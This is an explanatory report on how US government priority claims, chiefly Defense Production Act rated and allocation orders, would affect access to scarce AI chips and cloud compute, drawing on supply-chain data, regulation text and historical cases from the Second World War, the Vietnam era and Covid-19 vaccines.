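# Government priority claims on scarce AI compute and their effect on AI safety

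## Why AI compute is scarce and what a priority claim changes

A government priority claim on AI compute is a legal or contractual right that puts a government ahead of other customers for the computing power used to train and run AI models. Governments have long held such rights over other scarce goods, but compute is a newer target. In the United States, the main law is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the president put defence needs first in the supply of goods and services. These claims matter for AI safety because, when chips are scarce, companies can't train models and safety researchers can't run experiments on the chips that go to a defence department.

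### From wafer to data centre

Most AI compute comes from accelerators, chips built to do many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs are the best known. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. An accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars and draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a leading AI project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

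Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI accelerators but don't manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the logic die, which does the calculating. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the die. TSMC then joins dies and memory on a thin layer of silicon, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the logic die is made about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about eight weeks before. Even a government with first priority would therefore wait about four months for new chips, unless it took chips already in production for other customers.

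Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the tightest step in AI chip production from late 2024 to early 2025, and memory as the tightest after that. Over 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. An AI firm short of logic wafers could therefore still outbid a phone maker for them, but AI firms competed mostly with one another for packaging and memory.

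Outbidding other buyers has since become harder. TSMC ran its 3-nanometre lines, which make the newest accelerators, at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at or above 100% from late that year, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Customers have booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked for more capacity, but TSMC refused. A new fabrication plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Chipmakers are wary of building one because some memory makers went bankrupt in past gluts, and the memory industry cut investment in 2023 and 2024.

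CNAS wants fewer chips to go to China, and scarcity strengthens its case. The suppliers it quotes also have reasons to overstate demand. But Epoch AI's component estimates, based on company filings and chip specifications, also indicate scarcity. The two differ on which production step limits supply. Epoch AI expects memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027, with logic wafers a growing problem, while CNAS already ranks wafers among the tightest constraints. This matters to a government because priority at a step with spare capacity will not bring the finished chip any sooner.

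A finished accelerator also needs a building with transformers, switchgear and a connection to a grid with electricity to spare. CNAS found that power for data centres was the most common limit on expansion in 2024 and 2025. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, but OpenAI's executives said early in 2026 that their limit had shifted from power to chips. The two limits interact, because a company that expects to be short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. Priority for chips is also of little use to a government that has no powered site where it can install them.

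### Prices, growth and ownership in late 2026

Compute is scarce even though supply is growing very fast, because demand is growing faster. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI reported in October 2026, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Newer chips are also better suited to running AI agents, and Epoch AI estimated in *Data Insights* that capacity for that work grew 4.6-fold in a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI judged in *The Epoch Brief* that demand for tokens, the units of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

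Nvidia's data centre revenue for the quarter it reported in November 2026 was $107.6 billion, up 110% in a year. Shilov (2026) noted in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that the company's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion. Buyers and sellers have already committed a good deal of future supply.

Rental prices are the most direct sign of scarcity, though a noisy one. Nvidia's H100 rented for $3.28 an hour in early September 2026, up 22% in a month, even though the chip dates from 2022 and should be getting cheaper as better ones arrive. The Korean reporter 정 (2026) published these figures, from the trading platform Ornn, in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The newer B200 rented for $6.75 an hour. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reported that the cloud company Nebius was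 raising its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October.

Estimates of GPU rents depend on what is measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared that mid-October transaction price with a median advertised rate of $3.53. By late November, an index of implied prices had the B200 at $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That index may not be comparable with Ornn's, so the gap between $6.75 and $9.52 is weak evidence that rents rose 40% in under three months. The prices do support the claim that the H100, a four-year-old chip, still rents for more than ordinary depreciation would predict.

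Companies own most of the world's AI compute. Stanford HAI (2026) estimates that world capacity is equivalent to 17.1 million H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Much of the rest belongs to Chinese companies, AI developers that buy their own chips, and "neoclouds", younger firms such as CoreWeave that rent out accelerators.

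The share of AI compute owned by governments and universities is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's ownership data don't list either separately; the US national laboratories, for instance, fall under "Other". "Sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support, made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of those chips too. Summaries of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a dataset of more than 500 large systems, give industry about 80% of the computing power, which would leave roughly a fifth for governments and universities together. That figure is from early 2025 and covers only publicly known large systems, so their share of all accelerators is probably smaller today. Compute is also concentrated by country, as the customs records behind Epoch AI's *AI chips* hub indicate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the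 United States and about 10% in China.

The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, out of a world total in the tens of gigawatts. A government that presses its claim against a cloud company may therefore take compute from an AI developer that is not party to the dispute.

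### Five ways for a government to get compute

| Route | Who decides | Who pays | Who waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying at the market price | Buyer and seller | The government, at the going rate | The government, or a buyer it outbids |
| Reserving capacity by contract | Both sides, in advance | The government, often whether or not it uses the capacity | Customers who would otherwise have rented it |
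| Rated order | The government; the supplier must accept | The government, under the purchase contract | Customers with unrated orders |
| Allocation order | The government | Whoever receives the goods | Customers outside the favoured group |
| Requisition | The government | The government, as compensation | The owner and its tenants |

A market purchase gives the government no priority. It can offer more money, which is enough in most markets but may not be in this one, because chipmakers have committed much of their capacity to long contracts. CNAS observes that extra capacity for both memory and logic wafers is often "unavailable at any price". In those cases, compulsion lets the government get capacity it couldn't buy, which is the best argument for having such powers. The argument is weaker for rented compute, because someone will still give up a machine if the price is high enough.

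A government can reserve capacity before it needs it. A provider agrees to hold machines for the government, or to hand them over in stated circumstances such as a war. Other customers' orders may never be delayed, but those customers find less capacity on offer or sign contracts that warn of interruption. Unlike the compulsory routes, a reservation can encourage suppliers to build more. TSMC's chief executive has said he needs to be sure that customers' demand is real before he builds, and a long government commitment is one form of assurance. If that commitment leads a supplier to add capacity, the reservation may in the end have little effect on other customers.

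A rated order is a purchase order with a DPA priority rating, which the supplier must accept and fill before unrated orders. The government buys and pays for the goods. An allocation order requires a supplier to divide, set aside or direct its output or capacity in a specified way, and the government need not be the customer. Officials could use one to steer accelerators towards hospitals or a favoured AI company, and the recipients would pay for them. The government could therefore choose which private firms get chips even when it wants none for itself.

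In a requisition, the state takes possession of an existing cluster, or of chips in a warehouse, and owes the owner compensation, which a court may have to settle afterwards. This is the fastest route because it skips the months of manufacturing, but it is also the most disruptive. A customer behind a rated order gets its chips late, while a tenant of a requisitioned cluster loses machines in the middle of a job. The owner's compensation may not reach the tenant.

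All five depend on the physical fact that hardware is excludable, meaning that if one party has the chip, another does not. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out this fact. Priority is worth having only for something excludable. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, so a government can usually have them without depriving anybody.

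### Displacement

Displacement is the delay, loss or higher price that customers face when a priority claim moves ahead of their orders. The amount of displacement depends almost entirely on how full the order book is.

Suppose a supplier can ship 1,000 accelerators a week and has orders for 700. A government then places a priority order for 2,000. The supplier fills it within seven weeks from its 300 spare units a week, and every other customer still gets its chips on time. The government would have received its chips just as soon without priority.

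Suppose the same supplier already has orders for 50,000 chips, or 50 weeks of work. Without priority, the government's 2,000 chips would arrive after all the others. With priority, they go first and each arrives 50 weeks sooner, a gain of 100,000 chip-weeks. Each of the other 50,000 chips arrives two weeks later, a loss of 100,000 chip-weeks. The gain and the loss are equal because priority changes the order of delivery without adding any chips.

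Real suppliers are a little more flexible than this. TSMC has pushed its machines past planned capacity by putting off maintenance, and some customers will cancel if they have to wait. Fear of displacement can also make the queue longer. According to CNAS, chip buyers placed duplicate orders during the shortages after the Covid-19 pandemic to be sure of getting enough, and a buyer who expects the government to claim priority has the same reason to do so. Still, the basic trade-off shows up in practice, even without a government priority claim. When regulatory uncertainty held up sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, so American firms with confirmed orders for those chips gained the capacity that Chinese buyers lost.

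The delay may not fall evenly on customers either. A supplier with some discretion will protect the customers it most wants to keep, and TSMC already reserves capacity for steady buyers such as Apple even when they pay less. At a cloud company, customers who rent by the hour are the most likely to lose out, since they have no contract to enforce.

A single priority order may cause only a small average delay. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026 by Epoch AI's estimate, so a priority order for 100,000 would take up about eleven days of shipments. A long run of such orders, or one whose delay fell entirely on a single customer, would cause longer delays. If new compute grows 2.5-fold a year, an order that arrives three months late makes up about a fifth less of the quarter's new supply than if it had arrived on time. That is a real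 loss for an AI developer in a race, even though every chip is eventually delivered.

The price of a missing part is a poor guide to the damage its absence causes. Carmakers cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic, and by the time demand returned, chipmakers had given their place in line to other customers. Vehicles worth tens of thousands of dollars sat unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars each. CNAS cites an estimate that the shortage cost the industry $210 billion in 2021.

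## How a rated order works in American law

Title I of the Defense Production Act authorizes rated orders and allocation orders. Under Title III, the government makes loans, guarantees private loans, commits to purchases or pays subsidies so that companies build more capacity. Title VII contains the definitions, the rules for voluntary agreements between companies, and the law's expiry date.

Recent presidents have used Title III heavily. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) mentions its use for munitions, minerals and several kinds of energy, and puts the Defense Department's DPA budget request for fiscal 2027 at about $30.4 billion. In October 2026 the Trump administration turned to DPA funding to increase fuel refining, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

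Title III could ease a lasting shortage of AI compute, but only slowly, because a chip plant takes years to build. The U.S. Code also limits Title III loans to cases where private lenders won't offer reasonable terms, which profitable chipmakers would struggle to show. A government that needs accelerators this quarter therefore has to use Title I.

The Commerce Department applies Title I to most manufactured goods through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), a regulation in part 700 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The system is easiest to understand by following a single order, such as a Defense Department purchase of 500 AI servers.

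### Who may rate the order

Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegates the president's Title I powers to cabinet departments. For the server order, the Secretary of Defense first determines in writing that the programme behind it is necessary or appropriate for national defence. The Secretary of Energy does this for energy programmes, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for all other programmes, such as those for emergency preparedness.

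Commerce sets the rules for the order itself, because servers are "industrial resources", the category left over after food, energy, health, civil transport and water went to other departments. It has authorised five agencies to rate their own purchases, so it doesn't process each order. They are Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the government as a whole. *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs DPAS, explains this delegation.

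The regulation's list of approved programmes has no entry for AI. A military server order could probably go under A7, the symbol for electronic and communications equipment, or C9, for miscellaneous defence needs. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, has symbols for atomic energy programmes, and Homeland Security has one for intelligence and warning systems. The symbols don't affect priority, so a server order for a weapons laboratory ranks equally with one for the Army if both have a DO rating.

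"National defense" is defined broadly here and includes energy production, space, homeland security, critical infrastructure and military aid to other countries. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that presidents of both parties have kept stretching the term to subsidise favoured industries. Subsidies fall under Title III, but the same definition applies to rated orders.

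President Trump adjusted the delegations on 13 March 2026. According to the law firm Covington, the Secretary of Energy can now directly use powers over domestic energy supply that Commerce previously held. The order also confirms that department heads can use powers they already hold without first sending the president a recommendation. Neither change affects who can rate an order for chips, but both matter for the transformers and grid equipment that a data centre needs. Covington thinks DPA policy on energy may gradually shift from Commerce to the Energy Department.

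### What the order must contain and how the supplier must answer

A rated order needs a rating such as DO-A7, a delivery date, an authorised signature, and a statement that the supplier must follow DPAS. "Immediately" and "as soon as possible" don't count as delivery dates. A buyer can add a rating to an order it has already placed, and the supplier must give that order priority from the day it receives the change. Buyers can leave the rating off purchases below $125,000, or below half the federal threshold for simplified purchasing if that is higher, as long as they can get timely delivery without it. At current prices, a handful of accelerators would cost more than $125,000.

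An agency may not use a rating to get more than it needs, or to get it sooner than it needs. This rule is the main protection for other customers, but it is not a strong one, because the only routine check is the buyer's own signed certification that the order follows the rules.

The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. In an emergency preparedness order, the buyer can shorten this to as little as 6 hours if a disaster has occurred, or 12 hours if one is imminent. The supplier must give reasons for any rejection.

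A supplier usually has to accept a rated order. It can't charge more than it charges for comparable unrated orders, or impose different terms. If it can't meet the delivery date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can manage, but it can't reject a date because unrated orders have filled its schedule. A new DO order can't disrupt any rated order the supplier has already accepted, while a new DX order can disrupt earlier DO orders but not earlier DX orders.

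A supplier may refuse a rated order outright only on narrow grounds. It may turn away a buyer who won't meet its usual terms of sale or payment. It may also refuse to supply something it doesn't sell, or to serve a private firm that makes the same item itself. Another exception covers goods that a company keeps for its own use, which could matter a good deal for AI compute.

A supplier that accepts a rated order must schedule its work to meet the delivery date. It has to delay other customers' orders only if the rated order would otherwise be late, and then it must divert goods in production, or even finished goods awaiting delivery to an unrated customer. When two orders with the same rating conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first. Commerce can issue a directive that outranks even a DX order.

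### A server maker with a three-month backlog

Suppose the server maker ships 1,000 units a month and has three months of unrated orders. It owes 1,000 units to a bank by the end of month 1, 1,000 to a university by the end of month 2, and 1,000 to an AI startup by the end of month 3. On the first day of month 1, the Defense Department places its DO order for 500 units, due by the end of that month. Before any of those units ship, a DX order for 800 arrives with the same due date.

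The table gives the date each customer's last unit ships, assuming 30-day months and no change in the sequence of the unrated customers.

| Order | With no rated orders | With the DO order | With the DO and DX orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DX order, 800 units | – | – | Day 24 of month 1 |
| DO order, 500 units | – | Day 15 of month 1 | Day 9 of month 2 |
| Bank, 1,000 units | End of month 1 | Day 15 of month 2 | Day 9 of month 3 |
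| University, 1,000 units | End of month 2 | Day 15 of month 3 | Day 9 of month 4 |
| AI startup, 1,000 units | End of month 3 | Day 15 of month 4 | Day 9 of month 5 |

The DO order alone makes every unrated customer 15 days late, and adding the DX order makes them 39 days late. Part of the Defense Department's own DO order is also late, because the two rated orders together exceed a month's output. Only 200 of its 500 units ship on time, and the last of the other 300 ships nine days late. The server maker must tell the department about the delay at once and give a new date.

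Delivery dates make a large difference. If the DO order had come alone and been due at the end of month 3, the bank and the university would have received everything on time, and the only delay would have been 15 days for half of the startup's units. The total delay, in units times days, would have been a sixth as large. If the DX order had been due at the end of month 2, the maker could have met both rated deadlines and would have had no reason to put the DX order first.

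DPAS does not rank unrated customers against one another, so the server maker could serve the university and the startup before the bank, perhaps because it expects more business from them. The university and the startup would then each be nine days late, and the bank 99 days late. The total delay is the same as when all three are 39 days late, but the bank bears most of it.

### Liability and penalties

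The bank would probably lose if it sued the server maker. Under the U.S. Code, nobody owes damages for an act or failure to act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a DPA order, even if the order is invalid. The bank could argue that the rated orders caused only 39 of the 99 days of delay and that the maker chose to add the rest. But "indirectly" is a broad word, and the maker would argue that it covers those days too.

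This shield protects the supplier and gives the displaced customer nothing, so the bank simply absorbs the cost of waiting.

An ordinary bank, university or startup wouldn't qualify for what DPAS calls special priorities assistance from Commerce, because the help has to support an approved defence programme. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 rule does list late delivery of an unrated order as one of the usual reasons for giving it. A supplier can ask Commerce for an adjustment or exception to the rules. Commerce should answer within 25 working days, and the supplier then has 45 days to appeal.

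A supplier that wilfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, under the U.S. Code's *Penalties*. The fine is less than the price of a single accelerator, so prison and court orders are stronger threats. SkyWater Technology, an American chip foundry, warns in its *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025) that the government may seek an injunction that stops all of a supplier's other work until it completes its rated orders. The summary also lists a higher maximum of $50,000 and three years in prison under the Selective Service Act, an older law that also supports defence priorities.

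### Down the supply chain, as far as the border

The server maker must place rated orders with its suppliers for the parts it needs, using the same rating, and those suppliers must do the same with theirs. In the regulation's example, a company with a DO-A3 order for a ship's navigation system must use DO-A3 when it buys the semiconductors. As a result, a chip company may have to serve one private customer before another because of a government contract further up the chain.

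If parts won't arrive in time, the maker must use those it has in stock. It can then place a rated order within 90 days to replace them, but only at the DO level, even if it used the stock for a DX order.

Contractors can automatically pass the rating on when they buy parts that go into the product, packaging, services and maintenance supplies. They need special permission to use it for factory equipment, plant expansion or, in the words of the 2024 rule, "computers when not used as production items".

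A server maker with a rated order can use the rating to buy the accelerators that go inside its servers. But an AI company with a rated contract to deliver a model would probably need permission to use its rating to buy the cluster it trains on, because the cluster isn't part of what it delivers. It would have to apply to the government and show that it couldn't get the machines in time without a rating.

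A rated order has no legal force outside the United States, so Nvidia would have to honour one but TSMC's plants in Taiwan would not. The Defense Department has agreements with other countries that let it request priority delivery from their companies, and the 2024 rule names 16 of these countries. South Korea, home of the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, is on the list, but Taiwan isn't. The rule describes the help available under these agreements as informal.

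An American rating therefore can't move Nvidia up TSMC's queue. Nvidia would have to fill a rated order from the production capacity it already holds there, which would delay its other customers' orders rather than Apple's or AMD's. This makes a rated order for accelerators less disruptive to the chip industry as a whole but more harmful to AI companies.

### Can the government rate cloud computing?

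A rated order can probably cover rented AI compute, because Title I applies to services and facilities as well as goods. The 2024 rule defines services to include any effort needed for the "use of an industrial resource", which fits the rental of accelerators well. It defines facilities to include nearly all buildings and the services connected with using them, which would include a data centre. DPAS excludes certain emergency communications services covered by a separate executive order. A cloud company might invoke that exclusion for its network links, but it would be hard to justify for a training cluster.

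It is less clear what priority means when every machine is already in use. A supplier must fill a rated order "regardless of any other rated or unrated orders that have been accepted". Read literally, that would require a cloud company to take accelerators from a customer in the middle of a job. But the regulation's scheduling rules are about producing and delivering goods, and its examples are aircraft, radar sets and navigation systems. A cloud company could reasonably offer the government the next machines to become available. A DX order with an early delivery date would test whether that satisfies the regulation.

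The exception for a company's own goods also has more effect here. A supplier may refuse a rated order for something it makes or acquires only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that thing in the past two years. A developer that buys accelerators solely to train its own models could therefore refuse a rated order for them. If it had sold some, it would have to accept rated orders up to the quantity or share of production that it sold over those two years, whichever is greater. Commerce can override the exception, but only by a deliberate decision.

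Cloud companies that rent out accelerators, and tenants such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are therefore more exposed than developers that own their machines and don't rent them out. One other limit in Title I that matters for compute is that it excludes employment contracts, so the government can claim the machines but not the labor of the engineers who run them. Whether it can claim a trained model is a separate dispute.

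### Allocation orders

Priority ratings deal with one purchase at a time. With an allocation order, Commerce can direct a supplier's capacity as a whole. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions* sets out three types:

- A set-aside makes a supplier hold back capacity for rated orders that haven't arrived yet. Commerce could, for example, tell a cloud company to keep a tenth of its accelerators free.
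- A directive makes a supplier do something or stop doing it. Commerce could tell a chip company to switch a production line from gaming chips to accelerators.
- An allotment fixes the maximum quantity of a material, service or facility that may go to a specific defence use.

Commerce may use these orders only if ratings can't meet defence needs, or if relying on ratings would cause "severe and prolonged disruption" to the ordinary economy. The disruption test is relevant to compute because a long run of DX orders could leave some civilian customers with nothing for months. A set-aside of known size might do less damage, since everyone could plan around it.

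Before acting, Commerce must write a plan that names the suppliers, the quantities and the start and end dates, and that assesses the effect on the civilian market. It must spread the burden so that no supplier gives up a disproportionate share of its civilian business. This requirement doesn't extend to civilian customers, so a supplier could still choose which of them to cut.

### The "scarce and critical" findings

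Section 101(b) of the DPA requires the president to find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs would otherwise dislocate the civilian market enough to cause real hardship. This requirement would be a serious obstacle if it applied to every rated order, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as a condition on any use of Title I.

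The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* supports a narrower reading. The president needs the findings only to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market", which a purchase of 500 servers doesn't do.

Other evidence supports this reading. The next subsection, on energy, requires findings before the president may "require priority performance of contracts or orders" or control distribution, so Congress evidently could put a condition on rated orders when it wanted one. A note on the 1953 amendment records that Congress kept the priority powers for defence production and cut them back for the civilian market. Commerce's regulation includes the findings in its rules on allocation but has no such step for rated orders.

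The narrower reading is better, and practice during the Covid-19 pandemic also fits it. In March 2020 President Trump found that protective equipment and ventilators met the test, in an order that also let the health secretary control their distribution to civilians. The Congressional Research Service was summarising a bill rather than arguing the point, and may have oversimplified the law.

The law sets no threshold for how much of a company's output the government can rate before it is controlling general distribution. If it rated most of Nvidia's output for a year, the displaced customers could argue that it was effectively doing so. It is also unclear whether the restriction covers cloud services, because it mentions only a "material", while the power to allocate covers materials, services and facilities. The government might argue that it can direct the distribution of rented compute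 without making any findings. But DPAS defines materials to include services ancillary to their use, and renting out accelerators could count as such a service.

### Expiry, and a bill to limit Title I

Most of the DPA is temporary, and its latest expiry date is 11 December 2026. Congress last renewed it for a long period in 2018, to the end of September 2025, and later moved the date to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a 2 August draft of part of a stopgap spending bill, replaced that date with 11 December. The House took up the Senate's version of the stopgap on 1 September, according to the Congressional Record (2026).

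*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in early November that the stopgap was keeping a cybersecurity law in force until 11 December. The committee's draft extended that law and the DPA together, so the DPA's new date very probably took effect as drafted. Title I will lapse after that date unless Congress acts again.

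A lapse in the DPA wouldn't end every priority claim. DPAS also rests on the Selective Service Act, which gives the president separate power over defence priorities, though the regulation doesn't cite that law for allocation orders. The power to give priority to energy projects would also survive, because in 1975 Congress exempted it from the DPA's expiry. Congress can also backdate a renewal. The DPA amendments it passed in August 1991 took effect from October 1990.

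The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It would extend the DPA to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill.

The bill would let the president control civilian distribution only for a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service again describes the bill more broadly than its text, saying that this limit applies to all of Title I. The bill adds the limit only to the "scarce and critical" findings in section 101(b), so a Defense Department order for 500 servers would not require an emergency. The bill would tighten ordinary rated orders only slightly, by requiring them to be "necessary" for national defence, whereas "appropriate"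 is enough today.

Where the emergency requirement did apply, an existing emergency declaration might satisfy it. The bill requires only that the government use its powers "to address" an emergency the president has declared, and the declaration need not be new or specific to the shortage. President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, and his March 2026 order on delegations treats it as still in force.

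That declaration covers weaknesses in energy production and infrastructure, including critical minerals. Controlling the distribution of transformers would easily fall within it, but controlling the distribution of accelerators would not, since they consume electricity and add to the strain on the grid. The government might argue that AI helps run the grid, but the connection is weak. A president who wanted control over accelerators could more simply declare a new emergency, and nothing in the bill would prevent it.

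The bill's time limit is firmer. Control over civilian distribution could last for one year, and the president could extend it by up to 180 days after personally reporting to Congress that defence needs made this essential. The bill would also raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000. But it would let agencies waive regulations to speed up purchases of "critical technologies". If that term covered accelerators, an agency might be able to set aside some of the DPAS safeguards for the goods that are now most scarce.

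## What past priority orders did to customers without one

A priority rating helps an order only if most other orders in the queue rank lower. In 1941 and 1942, American officials gave top ratings to so much war production that factories could no longer use the ratings to decide what to make first.

### Rating inflation in the Second World War

The system began in the summer of 1940 with the letters A, B and C, each split into ten grades. A factory had to finish A-1 work before A-2 work, and so on. According to *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996), the top grade filled up because an official who gave a contract less than A-1 risked the blame if it ran late. Contractors could also rate the orders they placed with their own suppliers, and they tended to choose A-1 too. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten new grades, and they later added AA and AAA above it.

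The government had ordered more than industry could make, and new grades couldn't fix that. It placed over $100 billion of war contracts in the first half of 1942, more than the whole economy had produced in its best earlier year, according to *Defensive War*, part of a history of the wartime administration. Merchant shipbuilding used steel that the Navy needed, and the Navy used aluminium that was needed for aircraft. Some locomotive plants switched to making tanks even though the country needed locomotives more. A rating became a "hunting license", because its holder still had to find a supplier with metal to spare. In June 1942 manufacturers sent Washington as many as 130,000 applications for priority in a week.

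The War Production Board, which ran the system, first tried to decide centrally how much material each plant could buy. This scheme covered about 30,000 plants from the third quarter of 1942 and worked badly, partly because the Board had too few staff. In November the Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. Each agency that needed metal, such as the War Department or the Navy, submitted an estimate. The Board compared the total with expected supply and gave each agency a fixed quantity to divide among its contractors. Every share came with a number that worked like a ration ticket, and contractors passed it down the supply chain until it reached a mill. The plan took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and full effect on 1 July, and the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) counted fourteen agencies in it that summer.

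Ratings remained in use alongside the quotas, but a high rating no longer entitled a contractor to unlimited metal. For the last quarter of 1943, agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5% more than the Board expected the mills to make. The Board allotted 16.9 million, still about 10% more than expected output.

The evidence that the ratings failed is much stronger than the evidence that the quotas worked. Many historians credit the plan with rescuing American war production, but Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that it came too late to do so. Munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. In their statistical tests, growth in total output sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed around the end of 1943, with no break when the plan came in. Agencies didn't hand out all the steel they received, which suggests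 that the shortage had eased. It is harder to rule out that agencies trimmed their programmes once they knew quotas were coming.

Today the government gives the top rating, DX, more sparingly. *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022) reports that only 13 Defense Department programmes had a DX rating in 2018. Limiting DX keeps it meaningful, but leaves nearly all other defence work with the same DO rating.

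### Eastern Air Lines and the Vietnam War

Airliners had carried the same DO rating as military aircraft since the Korean War. When the United States escalated in Vietnam, the two competed for engines, landing gear and skilled workers, and their shared rating didn't determine which came first. In late 1965 the Defense Department tried to have the airliners' rating removed. The aviation industry objected, and the department backed down on condition that manufacturers put particular military orders first. Officials told firms they would receive formal directives if they resisted these informal requests.

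Eastern Air Lines ordered 99 jets from Douglas Aircraft, which became McDonnell Douglas in 1967. Ninety arrived late, by about 80 days on average. The head of Menasco, which made landing gear for Douglas, testified that serving Douglas first was in his firm's economic interest. He put military spare parts first anyway because he believed the law required it.

Eastern sued and won $24.5 million after the trial judge told the jury that only formal, written government orders could excuse a delay. The Fifth Circuit reversed the judgment in *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976). It held that informal government pressure could also excuse a delay, both under a contract clause covering "governmental priorities" and under the DPA's liability shield. It ordered a new trial, where a jury could separate delays caused by the military from those with other causes, such as poor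 management at Douglas.

Eastern therefore had to bear any loss the military programme caused, even though its planes had their own priority rating. The Fifth Circuit treated that rating as a tool of defence policy that officials could set aside, not as a right belonging to the customer.

The size of the loss was never clear. Eastern's expert put the lost profits at $23.4 million, while the manufacturer's expert thought the late deliveries had saved Eastern at least $1.3 million. Each was paid to help one side, but it is still striking that they disagreed about whether the delay had cost the airline anything.

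### What ratings did for Covid-19 vaccines

Between March 2020 and September 2021, the government signed 17 rated contracts for vaccines and treatments and another 20 for vaccine supplies such as vials and syringes. Every rated vaccine contract whose priority level is public was rated DO. HHS's *Public Health Supply Chain and Industrial Base One-Year Report* (2022) covers health goods more broadly and lists 66 ratings for government contracts, eight for industrial expansion and three for private contracts.

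Most of the vaccine contracts came from Operation Warp Speed, a federal programme that backed six vaccines before anyone knew which would work. The table draws on Bown's record of the contracts.

| Vaccine | DO rating added | First US authorisation by end of 2021 | Rating removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | 8 September 2020 | 18 December 2020 | – |
| Novavax | 10 September 2020 | None | 4 June 2021 |
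| Johnson & Johnson | 21 September 2020 | 27 February 2021 | – |
| AstraZeneca | 28 October 2020 | None | 4 June 2021 |
| Sanofi-GSK | 2020 | None | 4 June 2021 |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 22 December 2020 | 11 December 2020 | – |

By the end of February 2021, American plants had supplied the government with 55 million doses from Moderna and 48 million from Pfizer, more than any other country making the same vaccines had produced. The ratings probably helped Moderna most. It was a start-up without commercial factories, so it needed production lines owned by other companies and materials that older firms also wanted. But the government also paid several companies to build capacity before their trials had finished, and that money may have mattered more than the ratings.

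Pfizer offers a rough comparison. It refused a rated contract in July 2020 and made the vaccine in its own plants. It then ran short of inputs, perhaps because the other five companies had priority, and its chief executive asked for help under the DPA. Pfizer got its rating eleven days after its vaccine was authorised, when it was already close to delivering millions of doses. A large company with its own factories could evidently make a vaccine without priority, but it still had trouble getting inputs once its competitors had priority.

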